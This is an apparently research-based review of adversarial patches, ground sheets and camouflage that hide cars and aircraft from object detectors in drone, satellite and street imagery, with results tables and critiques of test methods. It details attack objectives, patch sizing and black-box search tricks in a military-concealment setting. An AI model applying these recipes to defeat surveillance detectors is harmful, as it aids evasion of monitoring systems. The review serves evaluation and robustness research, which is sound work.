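Computing delay matters little for a parked vehicle, but a car at 50 km/h covers 14 metres every second, so a pattern that arrives a few seconds late matches surroundings the car has already left. Ten such graphics cards draw more than 3 kilowatts at full load. Carrying them on the vehicle would add heat that an infrared camera could pick up. If they were kept elsewhere, the camouflage would depend on a data link that an opponent could jam or, if it uses radio, trace back to the vehicle.

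## How are aircraft and vehicles hidden in overhead images?

The roof fills most of a car's outline in an image taken from directly above, though it matters little in a view from behind. This makes the car easier to hide in one respect, because a single patterned sheet on the roof faces every camera overhead. The car can still point in any direction, so designers rotate the pattern at random while they optimise it.

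### What changes when the camera looks down

The main difficulty is that objects cover few pixels. Ground resolution, the width of ground that one pixel covers, can easily reach 3 cm from a low-flying drone, while 30 cm is typical of sharp commercial satellite pictures. The table gives the size in pixels of a car and of two patterns that Australian researchers printed for a test on real cars.

| Object | At 3 cm per pixel | At 30 cm per pixel |
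|---|---|---|
| Car, 4.5 × 1.8 m | 150 × 60 | 15 × 6 |
| Roof patch, 1.19 × 0.84 m | 40 × 28 | 4 × 3 |
| Ground strip, 3.2 × 0.2 m | 107 × 7 | 11 × 0.7 |

The researchers designed the roof patch as a grid of 200 × 160 points, or 32,000 points. The patch covers about 1,100 pixels in the drone picture, so each pixel averages the colours of 29 points. In the satellite picture it covers about 11 pixels, each averaging 2,900 points. A chequerboard of black and white 10 cm squares would be clear in the drone picture but almost uniformly grey in the satellite picture, where each pixel would mix nine squares. The ground strip is narrower than a satellite pixel, so its colours would also blend with the tarmac on either side.

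Aircraft leave more room for a pattern than vehicles do. A 60-metre airliner is 200 pixels long at 30 cm per pixel, which may be one reason Chinese researchers working on overhead images mostly choose aircraft. Aircraft sizes in pixels still vary widely. In the test images for *ColorFD* (Guo, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), aircraft measured from 30 × 30 to 300 × 300 pixels, so a patch that suits one aircraft could completely cover another.

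Light reaching a satellite passes through the whole atmosphere, where haze reduces the contrast between colours. Shadows can darken a patch, and the object's own shadow may show its outline on the ground however the object is painted.

### Roof patches and strips on the ground

A designer can put the adversarial pattern on the target or on the ground around it. Wang and colleagues' 2022 survey describes physical attacks as changes to the object, because nobody can alter a background such as the sky. In overhead images, though, the background is grass or tarmac, and the designer can lay a printed sheet on it. The vehicle then doesn't need to be painted, but it is protected only while it stays near the sheet.

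In 2020, Richard den Hollander and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, proposed patches as an alternative to camouflage nets for hiding aircraft from drone surveillance. They tested the patches only by editing images. For *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021), Du, Chen and colleagues at the University of Adelaide and the University of South Australia printed patches and filmed real cars in a side street from the tenth floor of a building, 40 metres up, and in a car park from a drone at 60 metres.

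They trained YOLOv3 on overhead pictures of cars, then optimised a pattern P for each scene to minimise

L = max(S) + 0.01 · NPS(P) + 2.5 · TV(P).

S is the set of objectness scores in the picture, NPS is the printability score, and TV (total variation) is a smoothness term. The two designs are a patch for the roof and a set of three strips on the ground, which form three sides of a rectangle so that a driver can park inside.

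On edited images of the side street, the strips lowered a car's objectness by 81% on average, compared with 71% for the roof patch. Random patterns in the same positions lowered it by 22% and 29%, respectively.

With printed patterns, the order reversed, and the roof patch worked better than the strips. The researchers divided a car's average objectness score with the pattern by its average without it, so a lower ratio means a stronger effect. For a grey car parked in the sun, the ratio was 0.25 with the roof patch and 0.43 with the strips. For a white car, it was 0.29 with the patch and 0.75 with the strips. A car that scored 0.9 without a pattern would score about 0.23 at a ratio of 0.25, which is below most detection thresholds, but about 0.68 at a ratio of 0.75.

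Results also varied between cars. With roof patches in the car park, the ratio was 0.21 for a blue car, 0.51 for the grey one and 0.75 for the white one. The blue car already had a lower score without the patch. The researchers didn't print a random pattern for comparison. This matters most for the white car, because its 25% drop is smaller than the 51% drop from a random roof pattern in edited images of the same car park. The experiment shows that printed patches can work from drone height, but not that they would work from a satellite, the paper's stated main concern.

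### The June 2026 transfer study

In June 2026, Woo and Lee studied the same question in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*. Both are at Incheon National University in South Korea, so this isn't Chinese work. They used the same two designs and formula, and added a version with strips on only the left and right of the car.

Their new results come from edited images of the side street. They optimised each design with and without simulated weather, which included rain, snow, fog, brightness changes and autumn colours. The table gives results on test images without added weather. Lower average precision and a larger drop in objectness indicate a stronger attack.

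| Pattern | Average precision (%) | Drop in objectness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.2 | – |
| Roof, random | 20.0 | 29.1 |
| Roof, optimised | 6.0 | 72.6 |
| Roof, optimised with weather | 4.1 | 53.8 |
| Three strips, random | 27.3 | 20.7 |
| Three strips, optimised | 7.5 | 85.5 |
| Three strips, optimised with weather | 4.9 | 79.4 |
| Two strips, random | 39.7 | 15.7 |
| Two strips, optimised | 10.9 | 67.4 |
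| Two strips, optimised with weather | 5.5 | 66.5 |

Woo and Lee conclude that three strips are the best design in edited images and that training on weather doesn't help. Both conclusions depend on the drop in objectness. But the roof patch beats the three strips on average precision, and weather training makes all three designs more effective by that measure. Both results also hold on test images with added weather. Average precision is more relevant to hiding a car, because it depends on which cars the detector reports.

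A random roof patch alone lowered average precision by 36 points, and optimising it brought the total drop to 50. Most of the drop came from covering the roof with an unfamiliar pattern, although Woo and Lee attribute it mainly to optimisation. Simulated weather alone lowered average precision for cars from 56% to 34%.

They also varied the weight on smoothness while optimising the three strips. With no smoothness term, objectness fell by only 33%. It fell by 81% with a weight of 1, 79% with 2.5 and 47% with 40, when the strip was almost one colour. Smoothness probably helped because the strips shrink to a few pixels across in the picture, where fine speckle averages out, although restricting the pattern would normally weaken a digital attack.

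The paper describes filming three cars fitted with printed patterns for its physical tests. However, all 11 physical scores are identical to those that Du and colleagues published in 2021, the totals of 5,225 and 2,126 video frames also match, and the table's caption cites that earlier paper. The study therefore appears to contain no new physical test. Its main finding, that strips do best in edited images and roof patches do best in reality, still depends on the Australian recordings, in which strips were tested on two parked cars.

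Woo and Lee offer a plausible explanation for the difference. A roof patch stays in the same position on the car as it moves, while the effect of the strips depends on their exact position around the car. A person laying paper strips on a street can't place them perfectly every time, as editing software can.

### AP-PA and patches for aircraft of different sizes

Lian, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection*, tested both placements on aircraft. They work at Northwestern Polytechnical University and call their method AP-PA (adaptive-patch-based physical attack). It makes one patch for all aircraft and resizes it to fit each one. If the detector's box around an aircraft is w pixels wide and h high, the side of the square patch is

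√(r · w · h),

where r is the share of the box that the patch should cover. With r at 0.05, a 100 × 80 box gets a 20 × 20 patch and a 50 × 40 box gets a 10 × 10 one. The program puts the patch at the centre of the aircraft or shifts it to one side by a distance proportional to the height of the box. It also varies the patch's rotation, lighting and noise.

The objective resembles the Australian one, but uses the average objectness score of all detected objects instead of the highest. In a picture of ten parked aircraft, all ten therefore influence the next change to the patch, rather than only the one with the highest score.

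Lian and colleagues trained ten detectors on DOTA, a collection of 2,806 overhead images with 15 kinds of object, and optimised the patches on aircraft images from RSOD, a smaller collection. The table gives average precision in per cent when the patch was optimised and tested on the same detector. The researchers treated the aircraft that each detector found in the unedited images as the correct answers, so the score without a patch is 100. YOLOv5n and YOLOv5x are the smallest and largest versions of YOLOv5.

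| Detector | Random noise on aircraft | AP-PA on aircraft | AP-PA beside aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 94.2 | 6.3 | 20.7 |
| YOLOv3 | 95.1 | 59.2 | 64.5 |
| YOLOv5n | 94.9 | 83.9 | 39.4 |
| YOLOv5x | 96.6 | 73.9 | 62.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | 81.4 | 32.9 | 30.3 |
| SSD | 75.7 | 25.1 | 44.6 |
| Swin Transformer | 89.1 | 73.6 | 57.9 |

The drop of up to 87.86 points given in the paper's abstract is the gap between noise and AP-PA on YOLOv2, the oldest YOLO version tested. The abstract's figure of 85.48 points for black-box attacks is also for YOLOv2, with a patch made for YOLOv5x. Newer detectors resisted much better. Every version of YOLOv5 stayed above 60% with patches on the aircraft, even when the patch designers had full access to the detector.

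Patches beside the aircraft worked better than patches on it against YOLOv5 and Swin Transformer. The researchers didn't test random noise beside the aircraft, reasoning that a patch there covers none of it. But in Woo and Lee's test, random strips around a car halved average precision, so some of the effect of patches beside aircraft may come from having any strange object nearby.

The patches have only 50 × 50 points. Patches with 150 × 150 points performed about equally well in most cases, and the researchers expected a simpler pattern to lose less in printing.

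The paper's tests are physical only in a limited sense. In one test, the researchers photographed patches and pasted the photographs onto aircraft in existing images. This captures the camera's effect on the colours, but not the effects of distance, haze or a curved fuselage. In another test, they put patches on model aircraft and photographed them from several angles and distances. They present these results as example pictures, without a success rate.

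### CBA and the pattern underneath

The same university group ran a much larger printed test a year later. In *CBA* (contextual background attack), Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023) moved the pattern to a sheet underneath the aircraft, which was left unpainted.

To make the sheet, the researchers photographed a model aircraft against a black backdrop and used software to separate the two. If p₀ is the photograph, M is a mask with 1 on the aircraft and 0 elsewhere, and p is the pattern, the combined picture is

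M · p₀ + (1 − M) · p.

Only the pattern changes during optimisation. The program pastes the combined picture beside real aircraft in RSOD images and lowers the average objectness of everything detected on the sheet and next to it. The researchers chose this arrangement because a hole cut to fit one aircraft doesn't fit another. The objective also includes a smoothness term with a weight of 1.5.

They then printed the sheets and photographed 18 model aircraft at 1:400 scale. The table gives the average confidence of six of the 20 detectors, each tested with patterns made for it. The researchers counted any confidence below 0.2 as zero.

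| Detector | No pattern | AP-PA on aircraft | AP-PA beside aircraft | CBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 0.86 | 0.04 | 0.77 | 0.00 |
| YOLOv3 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.01 |
| YOLOv5n | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.26 |
| SSD | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.00 |
| Swin Transformer | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.02 |

Printed AP-PA patches beside the aircraft had little effect on any of these detectors, although in edited images they had often worked better than patches on the aircraft. The same reversal occurred in the Australian test, which used different objects and detectors. This suggests that edited images poorly predict how a pattern on the ground will perform, unless the pattern surrounds the target, as CBA's does.

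The CBA pattern made for YOLOv5n also hid all 18 aircraft from seven other detectors. The paper's text gives 0.208 as the highest average confidence for any other detector, but its full results include 0.39 for YOLOv5m, a medium-sized version of YOLOv5.

The comparison with AP-PA favours CBA because CBA's sheet surrounds the aircraft, while an AP-PA patch is smaller. The researchers also printed AP-PA patches at the same size and position as CBA's sheet. They report that these patches had almost no effect, but show this only in an example. They don't report a test with an ordinary busy print under the aircraft.

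The CBA sheet made for YOLOv2 left the average confidence at 0.88 for YOLOv3 and 0.82 for YOLOv5n, about the same as with no sheet. A colourful background alone therefore doesn't hide an aircraft from those two detectors. The same sheet reduced RetinaNet's confidence from 0.99 to 0.21, so other detectors may be easier to confuse.

At 1:400 scale, a model of a 60-metre airliner is 15 cm long and fits on a sheet of office paper. A full-size sheet under the real aircraft would cover about 3,600 square metres, half a football pitch, and would have to withstand wind, rain and the aircraft's wheels. It would also be very conspicuous to a person viewing the image. A camera one metre above the model reproduces the view from 400 metres, but not the haze over that distance. Full-size tests from above have used cars, including the wrapped car that Di and colleagues photographed from a drone.

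Designers can also optimise the size of the sheet. Woo and Lee describe a 2025 method by H. Li and colleagues that balances a background patch's attack strength against its area. It searches for Pareto-efficient designs, meaning that no alternative is both smaller and more effective. If a 900-square-metre sheet hid an aircraft 80% of the time and a 3,600-square-metre sheet hid it 85% of the time, both could be Pareto-efficient, but most users would probably prefer the smaller one.

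### Matching the digital patch to the printed one

Patches often work less well in the real world than in edited images, and part of this gap comes from how they are optimised. A program that pastes a patch into a hazy evening photograph normally keeps the patch's colours clean and bright, as if it were lit separately from the ground. The optimised patch then depends on colours that a camera would never record in that scene.

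Earlier methods varied an adversarial patch's brightness at random and limited it to printable colours. *Digital-to-Physical Visual Consistency Optimization for Adversarial Patch Generation in Remote Sensing Scenes* (Beihang University, 2024) adds harmonisation, which adjusts the pasted patch to match the background's imaging conditions before the detector processes the picture. RAUCA's renderer does something similar for cars by adding the scene's light and fog to the paint.

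The researchers report that harmonisation worked in tests on aerial object detection, which they ran in 3D scenes rendered by a graphics engine so that they could control the light and other conditions. Such tests can show whether the patch's colours suit the surroundings, but not whether a printer and a real camera would reproduce those colours. Three of the researchers later moved from patches to camouflage in *Physical Adversarial Camouflage Generation in Optical Remote Sensing Images* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

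### Plain coloured squares

In August 2026, Guo and colleagues at Beijing University of Chemical Technology published a method that hides an aircraft with four small squares, each a single colour. Averaging the pixels inside a red square still gives red, so plain squares should survive low resolution better than intricate patterns. The squares also leave only a few positions and colours to choose, which makes a black-box search practical. The search needs only the detector's boxes, labels and confidence scores.

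The method first searches for the most sensitive parts of the aircraft. It slides a coloured square over the picture, one position and colour at a time, and records how much the detector's confidence changes. It leaves the colour on the area with the strongest response, then repeats the search for the next area. On twin-engine jets, the sensitive areas for all three detectors were mostly around the wings and the front and middle of the fuselage.

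Differential evolution, the gradient-free search that Sun and colleagues used for their dual camouflage, then refines the positions and colours. Guo and colleagues changed how it handles several aircraft in one picture. For example, the current squares might leave two aircraft with scores of 0.9 and 0.2, a total of 1.1, while a new set gives 0.3 and 0.9, a total of 1.2. An ordinary search would reject the new set because its total is higher. The modified search applies the new squares to the first aircraft only, which gives 0.3 and 0.2, and keeps that combination.

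The researchers tested the method on 407 aircraft in 100 overhead images. When the search was limited to sensitive areas, YOLOv3u and YOLOv5u, updated versions of the two YOLO detectors, missed 79–80% of the aircraft. They missed 70% and 59% respectively with AP-PA, and at most 5% with no pattern. Faster R-CNN missed 88% with the limited search but 95% when the squares could go anywhere on the aircraft. The researchers suspect that Faster R-CNN's final scores are a poor guide to sensitive areas because it works in two stages.

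AP-PA performed worse than the squares on both YOLO detectors, even though it had access to the detector's internals. The comparison is uneven, because AP-PA makes a single patch to use on all aircraft, while the new method computes separate squares for each aircraft in each picture. Someone hiding a real aircraft can't query the detector with a photograph that an opponent hasn't taken yet.

In a small physical test, the team cut squares from coloured paper and stuck them on four alloy model aircraft, including a Boeing 777 and an Airbus A380. YOLOv5u missed all four, even though the paper colours were slightly off and the hand-placed squares had shifted a little. The camera stayed in one position, and the team didn't test the paper squares on the other two detectors.

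## How is physical-world robustness tested?

Researchers tested the paper squares with a real camera, but a simulator could have covered thousands more views. Researchers have less control and can test fewer conditions as tests become more realistic, and this is true of all the tests in this field.

### From edited images to real vehicles

The table lists the four main kinds of test, from least to most realistic.

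| Test | What researchers can control | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Edited photograph | The photograph, and the pattern's size, position and angle | Printing and, usually, the light falling on the pattern |
| Simulator | Weather, sun, camera position, vehicle and street | Printing, a real camera, and any shine or shadow that the graphics engine gets wrong |
| Printed scale model | Camera position and, indoors, the light | A real car's paint and glass, long distances and haze |
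| Full-size object | The vehicle, the place and the camera position | Any weather or light that did not occur on the day |

Edited photographs can give the wrong ranking of attacks. In the Australian test on cars, ground strips worked better than roof patches in edited images but worse once the researchers had printed both.

Tests on scale models can make a pattern seem more or less effective than it would be on a real car. A 1:12 car photographed from 2 metres away fills as much of the picture as a real car at 24 metres, but the light crosses only 2 metres of air, so the pattern's colours reach the camera with more contrast. On the other hand, a sticker 1 mm out of place on the model corresponds to an error of 12 mm on the car, so careless handwork weakens the pattern more.

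*AdvScene* (2026) describes two test collections that fall between these categories. APRICOT contains over 1,000 labelled photographs of printed patches in real surroundings, and REAP inserts patches, adjusted for perspective and lighting, into real driving images. In both, the camera's position is fixed once the photograph is taken. *AdvScene* instead reconstructs real places from photographs so that researchers can vary the conditions within them.

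### Why simulators dominate

To test camouflage on a real car on the road, researchers first have to close the road. Jiang and colleagues point out that they must then coat or sticker the car and photograph it while the weather, light, distance and angle vary. Researchers cannot recreate exactly the same conditions to test the next pattern.

In the CARLA simulator, researchers can change a car's texture and render the same scenes again with the sun, clouds and camera in the same positions. Any change in the detector's output then comes from the texture. The simulator also tracks the car's position, so it can draw the correct box in every image without human labelling.

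The number of conditions is another reason. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026), the Harbin study that optimises on several detectors, uses four kinds of light, eight distances, six camera heights and 36 directions, which allow 6,912 combinations at each location. Photographing them all for a single pattern would take 115 hours at one picture a minute, and the light would change during that time.

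This control doesn't guarantee realism. *PADetBench*, a benchmark described below, asks readers to pick out the simulated images from a set in which every image is simulated. That shows the graphics can fool people, but a detector may still respond differently to simulated and real paint.

### DCI: three patterns in seven scenes

DCI (Discrete and Continuous Instant-level) is a set of simulated images for comparing camouflage methods. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Benchmarking the Physical-world Adversarial Robustness of Vehicle Detection*, a short paper from Beihang University. Jiang and colleagues then published a longer version with CETC's Information Science Academy. Two of the researchers on the first paper belonged to the laboratory that developed DAS, one of the methods tested, although DAS came last overall.

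DCI tests camouflage on a car drawn with the differentiable renderer that FCA uses and placed in a street scene from CARLA. Earlier methods passed only positions from CARLA to the renderer, so the car looked equally bright at noon and at night. DCI also passes the colour, strength and direction of the light. The renderer still leaves out reflections, which hid most of the DAS and FCA patterns when Suryanto's team moved them to a game engine. DCI is therefore an easier test for those two methods than a full simulation would be.

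The third method, NUDT's ASA, works on heat maps of the detector's attention, as DAS does, but is designed to weaken the response to the vehicle and strengthen the response to the background.

DCI has two parts. The discrete part varies the camera's angle and distance across more than 20,000 positions. The continuous part follows seven scripted scenes, each run at clear noon, on a clear night and at a wet, cloudy sunset. The detectors are YOLOv3, YOLOv6 and Faster R-CNN, and the vehicle is a virtual Audi E-Tron. The table gives average precision for "car" in per cent, averaged over the three detectors and the three weather conditions.

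| Scene | Camera | Plain | FCA | ASA | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic circle | Monitor | 57 | 42 | 46 | 35 |
| Leaving a car park | Driver | 30 | 17 | 11 | 17 |
| Stationary A | Driver | 68 | 54 | 43 | 57 |
| Straight road A | Driver | 82 | 79 | 71 | 81 |
| Left turn | Driver | 44 | 49 | 44 | 50 |
| Stationary B | Driver | 100 | 90 | 79 | 91 |
| Straight road B | Driver | 77 | 72 | 60 | 74 |
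| Overall | – | 65 | 57 | 51 | 58 |

ASA lowered the overall score by 14.51 percentage points, compared with 7.71 for FCA and 7.34 for DAS. Most of its lead came from YOLOv3, where it lowered the score by 24 points, while FCA and DAS lowered it by 8 or 9. ASA and DAS lowered YOLOv6's score by the same amount, just under 8 points.

YOLOv6 was the hardest detector to fool. Its average drop was 6.8 percentage points when calculated from the published scores, while Faster R-CNN lost 9.3 points and YOLOv3 lost 13.4. Both papers' abstracts give the YOLOv6 drop as 6.59%, but the text gives 6.79%.

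The 12 "Overall" scores seem to come from the seven scripted scenes, in three kinds of weather, although the papers present them as the result for the discrete part. Each score matches the average of the scripted-scene scores for the same detector and pattern, ten to within 0.01 of a point and two to within about 0.1. The papers therefore seem to give no separate result for the 20,000 positions.

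In the left-turn scene, the FCA and DAS patterns made the car easier to detect. Results also depended heavily on the light, although both papers describe them as similar across weather conditions. On straight road B, ASA lowered YOLOv3's score by 48 points at noon but only 3 at night. At the traffic circle, YOLOv3 scored 77% on the plain car at noon and 39% at night.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that attack methods may be approaching a limit, because the precision-recall curves for all three patterns had similar shapes in the car-park scene even though nothing restricted how strongly each pattern could change the car. But the detectors performed poorly there even on the plain car, so the patterns could not differ much in how far they reduced detection. ASA also still produced a clearly lower score than the others.

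Later results are also evidence against a limit. In the simulated tests for *R-PGA*, the improved RAUCA pattern lowered YOLOv3's score far more than FCA did. The DCI patterns may not have been fully optimised, because the program went through the training images only once, with a step size of 0.00001. If colour values run from 0 to 1 and each step moves them by at most that amount, 20,000 images could shift a colour by at most 0.2.

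### PADetBench: eight vehicle patterns on 48 detectors

*PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024) is a much larger comparison run in CARLA. It covers 48 detectors and 23 attacks on vehicles, people and traffic signs, with more than 8,000 evaluations, each a run of one detector on one set of images. The lead author, Lian Jiawei, also led the AP-PA and CBA studies on aircraft.

Each vehicle pattern appears in 7,200 images, with the same streets, camera positions and light used for every pattern. One further set shows the plain car, and another shows it covered in random noise. The main measure is recall, which counts a detection as correct if the predicted box overlaps the true box by at least half.

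The table gives recall in per cent, ordered from the most effective pattern to the least. The first column of figures shows the average of the published results for the 48 detectors. DTA, FCA and AP-PA share a row because their averages are very close.

| Pattern | 48 detectors | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACTIVE | 68 | 27 | 90 |
| CAMOU | 73 | 34 | 89 |
| POOPatch | 76 | 42 | 92 |
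| Random noise | 82 | 48 | 92 |
| RPAU | 83 | 53 | 92 |
| DTA, FCA and AP-PA | 84–86 | 49–60 | 93–96 |
| 3D²Fool | 90 | 75 | 97 |
| None | 94 | 85 | 98 |

Five of the eight patterns hid the car less well than random noise. Three of the five were designed for other purposes: 3D²Fool to mislead software that estimates distance, RPAU for cameras on drones, and AP-PA for aircraft seen from above. But the other two, FCA and DTA, do target vehicle detectors. FCA also did worse than a random pattern when Suryanto's group tested it on YOLOv3.

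ACTIVE was the most effective pattern, lowering average recall by 26 points. Noise alone lowered it by 12, so the optimisation accounts for the other 14. CAMOU, the oldest vehicle method in the comparison, came second.

Recall depended more on the detector than on the pattern. With the ACTIVE pattern on the car, recall ranged from 23% for DETR, an early transformer-based detector, to 97% for DDQ, a newer one. YOLOv5 found at least 97% of the cars with every pattern. The paper also names EfficientNet, RTMDet and the YOLO family as robust, and suggests that attacks fail on the robust detectors because attack designers optimised their patterns against older ones.

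The paper puts ACTIVE's attack success above 70% on some detectors. Calculated from recall, the highest is 69%, against DETR.

Lian and colleagues found the attacks less effective than the original papers had reported, which they attribute to newer detectors and a wider range of conditions. Patches that covered only the front of an object did much worse from other angles, so the researchers extended them over the whole surface. This makes the comparison more even, but it means those patches were not tested as originally designed.

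Recall can make a detector look more robust than it is in use, probably because it counts a correct box even when the detector's confidence is very low. With ACTIVE on the car, DINO's recall fell only from 98% to 88%, while its average precision fell from 78% to 24%. An operator who ignored low-confidence boxes would miss many of the cars that count as found. Noise alone lowered DINO's average precision to 35%, so by this measure too, much of the drop comes from unfamiliar paint.

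### What a sound test needs

A sound test starts with a clean baseline, a set of pictures of the same vehicle without the pattern. Nearly every study includes one, because otherwise researchers couldn't tell whether the pattern had fooled the detector or the detector was already failing.

The control that researchers most often leave out is an unoptimised pattern that is equally busy. DCI lacks this control, as do the physical tests of ACTIVE and the Australian roof patch. In PADetBench, FCA cut Faster R-CNN's recall from 85% to about 60%, which would look like a success if reported alone, but random noise cut it to 48%.

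*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) includes grey, white and random-noise patches as controls. The plain patches measure the effect of covering part of the vehicle, and the noise adds the effect of an irregular surface. Even the noise may not match camouflage closely, because its fine grain blurs with distance while the large shapes of most camouflage do not. Researchers could make a closer control by shuffling large blocks of the finished pattern, which would keep its colours and contrast but break up the optimised design.

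The test also needs to include detectors that weren't used to design the pattern. Many papers now include some, but these are often closely related to the detector used in the design, such as YOLOv5 for a pattern optimised on YOLOv3. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* optimises on YOLOv3 and three networks of other types, then tests on the remaining detectors in its collection. The DCI papers don't say which detector they used to optimise their patterns, so readers can't tell which of the three results measure transfer.

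Researchers have to photograph the plain and patterned vehicles in the same light, which is easy in a simulator but rarely achieved exactly outdoors. At DCI's traffic circle, darkness caused a 38-point difference in YOLOv3's scores. If a researcher had photographed the plain car at noon and a painted one at night, that difference would have looked like an effect of the paint.

Finally, the test needs enough independent images. If a detector finds a painted car in 60 of 100 photographs, each taken from a different place, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points at the 95% confidence level. A video can contain 1,000 frames in under a minute, but if those frames show only 20 distinct views, they provide little more information than 20 photographs. The margin is then about 21 points, which is larger than many of the reported differences between methods.

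Simulated images can be repetitive in the same way. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* reduces the problem by optimising at 60 locations and testing at 20 others, so the pattern can't do well just by fitting a particular street. The PADetBench test that varies only the weather seems to use just 80 images per pattern, since almost all its recall scores are multiples of 1/80. With that few images, one missed car changes recall by 1.25 percentage points.

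In physical tests, the number of printed copies matters as well as the number of photographs. The toy-car test for FCA used 144 photographs of the same toy, so a crease in the paper or a colour shift in printing would have appeared in every picture. Researchers would have to print several copies of each pattern and test them separately to find out how much the result depends on a particular print.

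## Does it work on a full-size vehicle?

Tests of whole-vehicle patterns described as "real-world" usually use scale models, because wrapping a real car is slow and expensive. Liang and colleagues used 1:24 models of an Audi in 2025, and *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, from a Harbin group, used a 1:18 factory model in 2026.

In March 2026, Di and colleagues at the Xi'an Research Institute of High Technology published a test of a full-coverage pattern on a real car, which they describe as the first to measure the effect. Huang and colleagues' 2019 test on two real cars had covered only a narrow range of angles. The Xi'an pattern made one older detector miss the car noticeably more often but had little effect on newer ones. It also worked much less well on the real car than in simulation.

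### Moving the pattern to a Peugeot 307

The texture came from the group's earlier work. They had optimised it against YOLOv3 on a virtual car and tried it on a 1:24 scale model. The real car was a different type, a Peugeot 307 saloon with differently shaped panels, so they had to transfer the texture to its body.

They first matched the parts of the two cars, bonnet to bonnet and door to door. For each part, a formula converts a position u_s on the original car's flat texture into a position u_t on the Peugeot's:

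u_t = D · S · u_s + t.

S stretches the texture horizontally and vertically, D turns or mirrors it, and t shifts it. If the original door were 100 units wide and the Peugeot's 110, S would stretch the pattern horizontally by a factor of 1.1, so a 10-unit blotch would become 11 units wide.

The researchers scaled each region separately, so that a poor fit on the roof would not distort the doors. They then blended the seams with a method that removes the visible step between regions but keeps the contrasts inside each. They used a neural network called SwinIR to enlarge the result to full size and fill in detail, checked that a printer could reproduce the colours, and chose a matte film to limit glare. They did not optimise the pattern again for the Peugeot.

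### The daytime results

The researchers parked the car facing north, south, east and west. They photographed it while walking around it at two distances, and also from a rooftop about two storeys up. They took 394 photographs in total, but the paper doesn't say how many show the car bare and how many show it wrapped. Three of the miss rates for the wrapped car match 34, 21 and 5 out of 200, so about half the photographs probably show the wrap, although the other rates don't fit a total of 200.

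They ran six detectors with public weights trained on COCO. RT-DETR is a transformer detector designed for speed, and YOLO11 is the newest YOLO version in the test. YOLOv3 is not among the six, so every result measures transfer to other detectors. The table gives average precision (AP50) and miss rate in per cent.

| Detector | AP50, bare | AP50, wrapped | Miss rate, bare | Miss rate, wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
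| YOLOv5 | 98.80 | 94.06 | 3.87 | 17.00 |
| YOLOv8 | 98.67 | 95.93 | 4.66 | 10.50 |
| YOLO11 | 99.04 | 97.21 | 4.39 | 7.35 |
| RT-DETR | 99.50 | 98.43 | 0.00 | 2.50 |
| SSD | 99.50 | 98.50 | 14.10 | 12.70 |
| Faster R-CNN | 97.40 | 92.00 | 13.60 | 10.40 |

Only YOLOv5's 13-point rise is clearly larger than chance could produce. With about 200 photographs of each kind, its margin of error is about 6 points. YOLOv8's rise of 5.8 points barely exceeds its margin of about 5. The changes for YOLO11, SSD and Faster R-CNN are within the margin, and RT-DETR's is borderline. The true margins are wider, because photographs taken on a walk around one car resemble each other.

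YOLOv5 also drew correct boxes around most of the cars it missed, but their scores were too low to count as detections. Average precision covers all thresholds, so it can't be much higher than the share of cars that have a correct box at any score. An AP50 of 94% therefore means that roughly 94% or more of the wrapped cars had a correct box, although only 83% were reported. A lower threshold would have recovered most of the missing cars.

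### How much of the effect survived

Di and colleagues also give miss rates for three of the detectors on the simulated car and the scale model. Each cell in the table shows the miss rate in per cent without the pattern, then with it, then the change in percentage points.

| Detector | Simulation | 1:24 model | Real car |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 28.78 → 59.50 (+30.7) | 31.56 → 19.84 (−11.7) | 3.87 → 17.00 (+13.1) |
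| YOLOv8 | 29.20 → 63.20 (+34.0) | 39.66 → 47.29 (+7.6) | 4.66 → 10.50 (+5.8) |
| RT-DETR | 13.09 → 63.27 (+50.2) | 32.78 → 62.78 (+30.0) | 0.00 → 2.50 (+2.5) |

For YOLOv5, the effect shrank by 57%, from 30.7 points in simulation to 13.1 on the car. The paper rounds this to about 60%. It gives no equivalent figure for the other two detectors, but the effect shrank more for both, by 83% for YOLOv8 and 95% for RT-DETR.

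These percentages come from two different sets of pictures. YOLOv5 missed 29% of the plain cars in simulation but only 4% of the bare car in the photographs, so the simulated views were much harder even without camouflage. A pattern that lowers every score by 0.2 will hide a car that scored 0.4, but not one that scored 0.9. Some of the loss may therefore come from the choice of distances and angles. Rendering the virtual car from the same positions as the real camera would help separate the two causes.

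The size of the loss also depends on the measure used. Peng and colleagues' attack success rate compares the share of cars detected with and without the pattern. Against YOLOv5, it falls from 43% in simulation to 14% on the real car, a relative loss of 68%.

In the scale-model test, YOLOv5 missed the patterned model less often than the plain one, but its precision fell from 97% to 45%. For every 100 appearances of the plain model, the detector drew about 68 correct boxes and 2 false ones. With the pattern, it drew about 80 correct boxes and 97 false ones. The pattern caused many false detections but did not hide the car. The paper doesn't describe the false boxes, but any that put a wrong label on the car would still have shown an analyst where it was.

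The effect also disappeared at different stages for different detectors. Against YOLOv8, nearly all of the loss came between the simulation and the scale model. Against RT-DETR, the pattern still added 30 points to the miss rate on the scale model but had almost no effect on the real car. A single cause, such as poor printing, would not easily explain both results.

### What could explain the loss

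Di and colleagues offer three explanations: the transfer to another car damaged the pattern, outdoor light and printing changed how it looked, and training on a dataset as large as COCO makes detectors hard to fool.

They could have tested the first by rendering the transferred texture on a virtual Peugeot, but report no such test. Evidence from other groups is mixed. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, a pattern made for an SUV remained effective on a sports car and a minibus, and ACTIVE also worked on new car models in simulation. But PAV-Camou stopped working against YOLOv3 when Liu and colleagues left out the step that reduces stretching.

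Enlarging the pattern probably did less harm than the researchers suggest. When a real car and a scale model look the same size in a photograph, the camera captures the same amount of detail from each, so the detail SwinIR added would matter only in close-up photographs.

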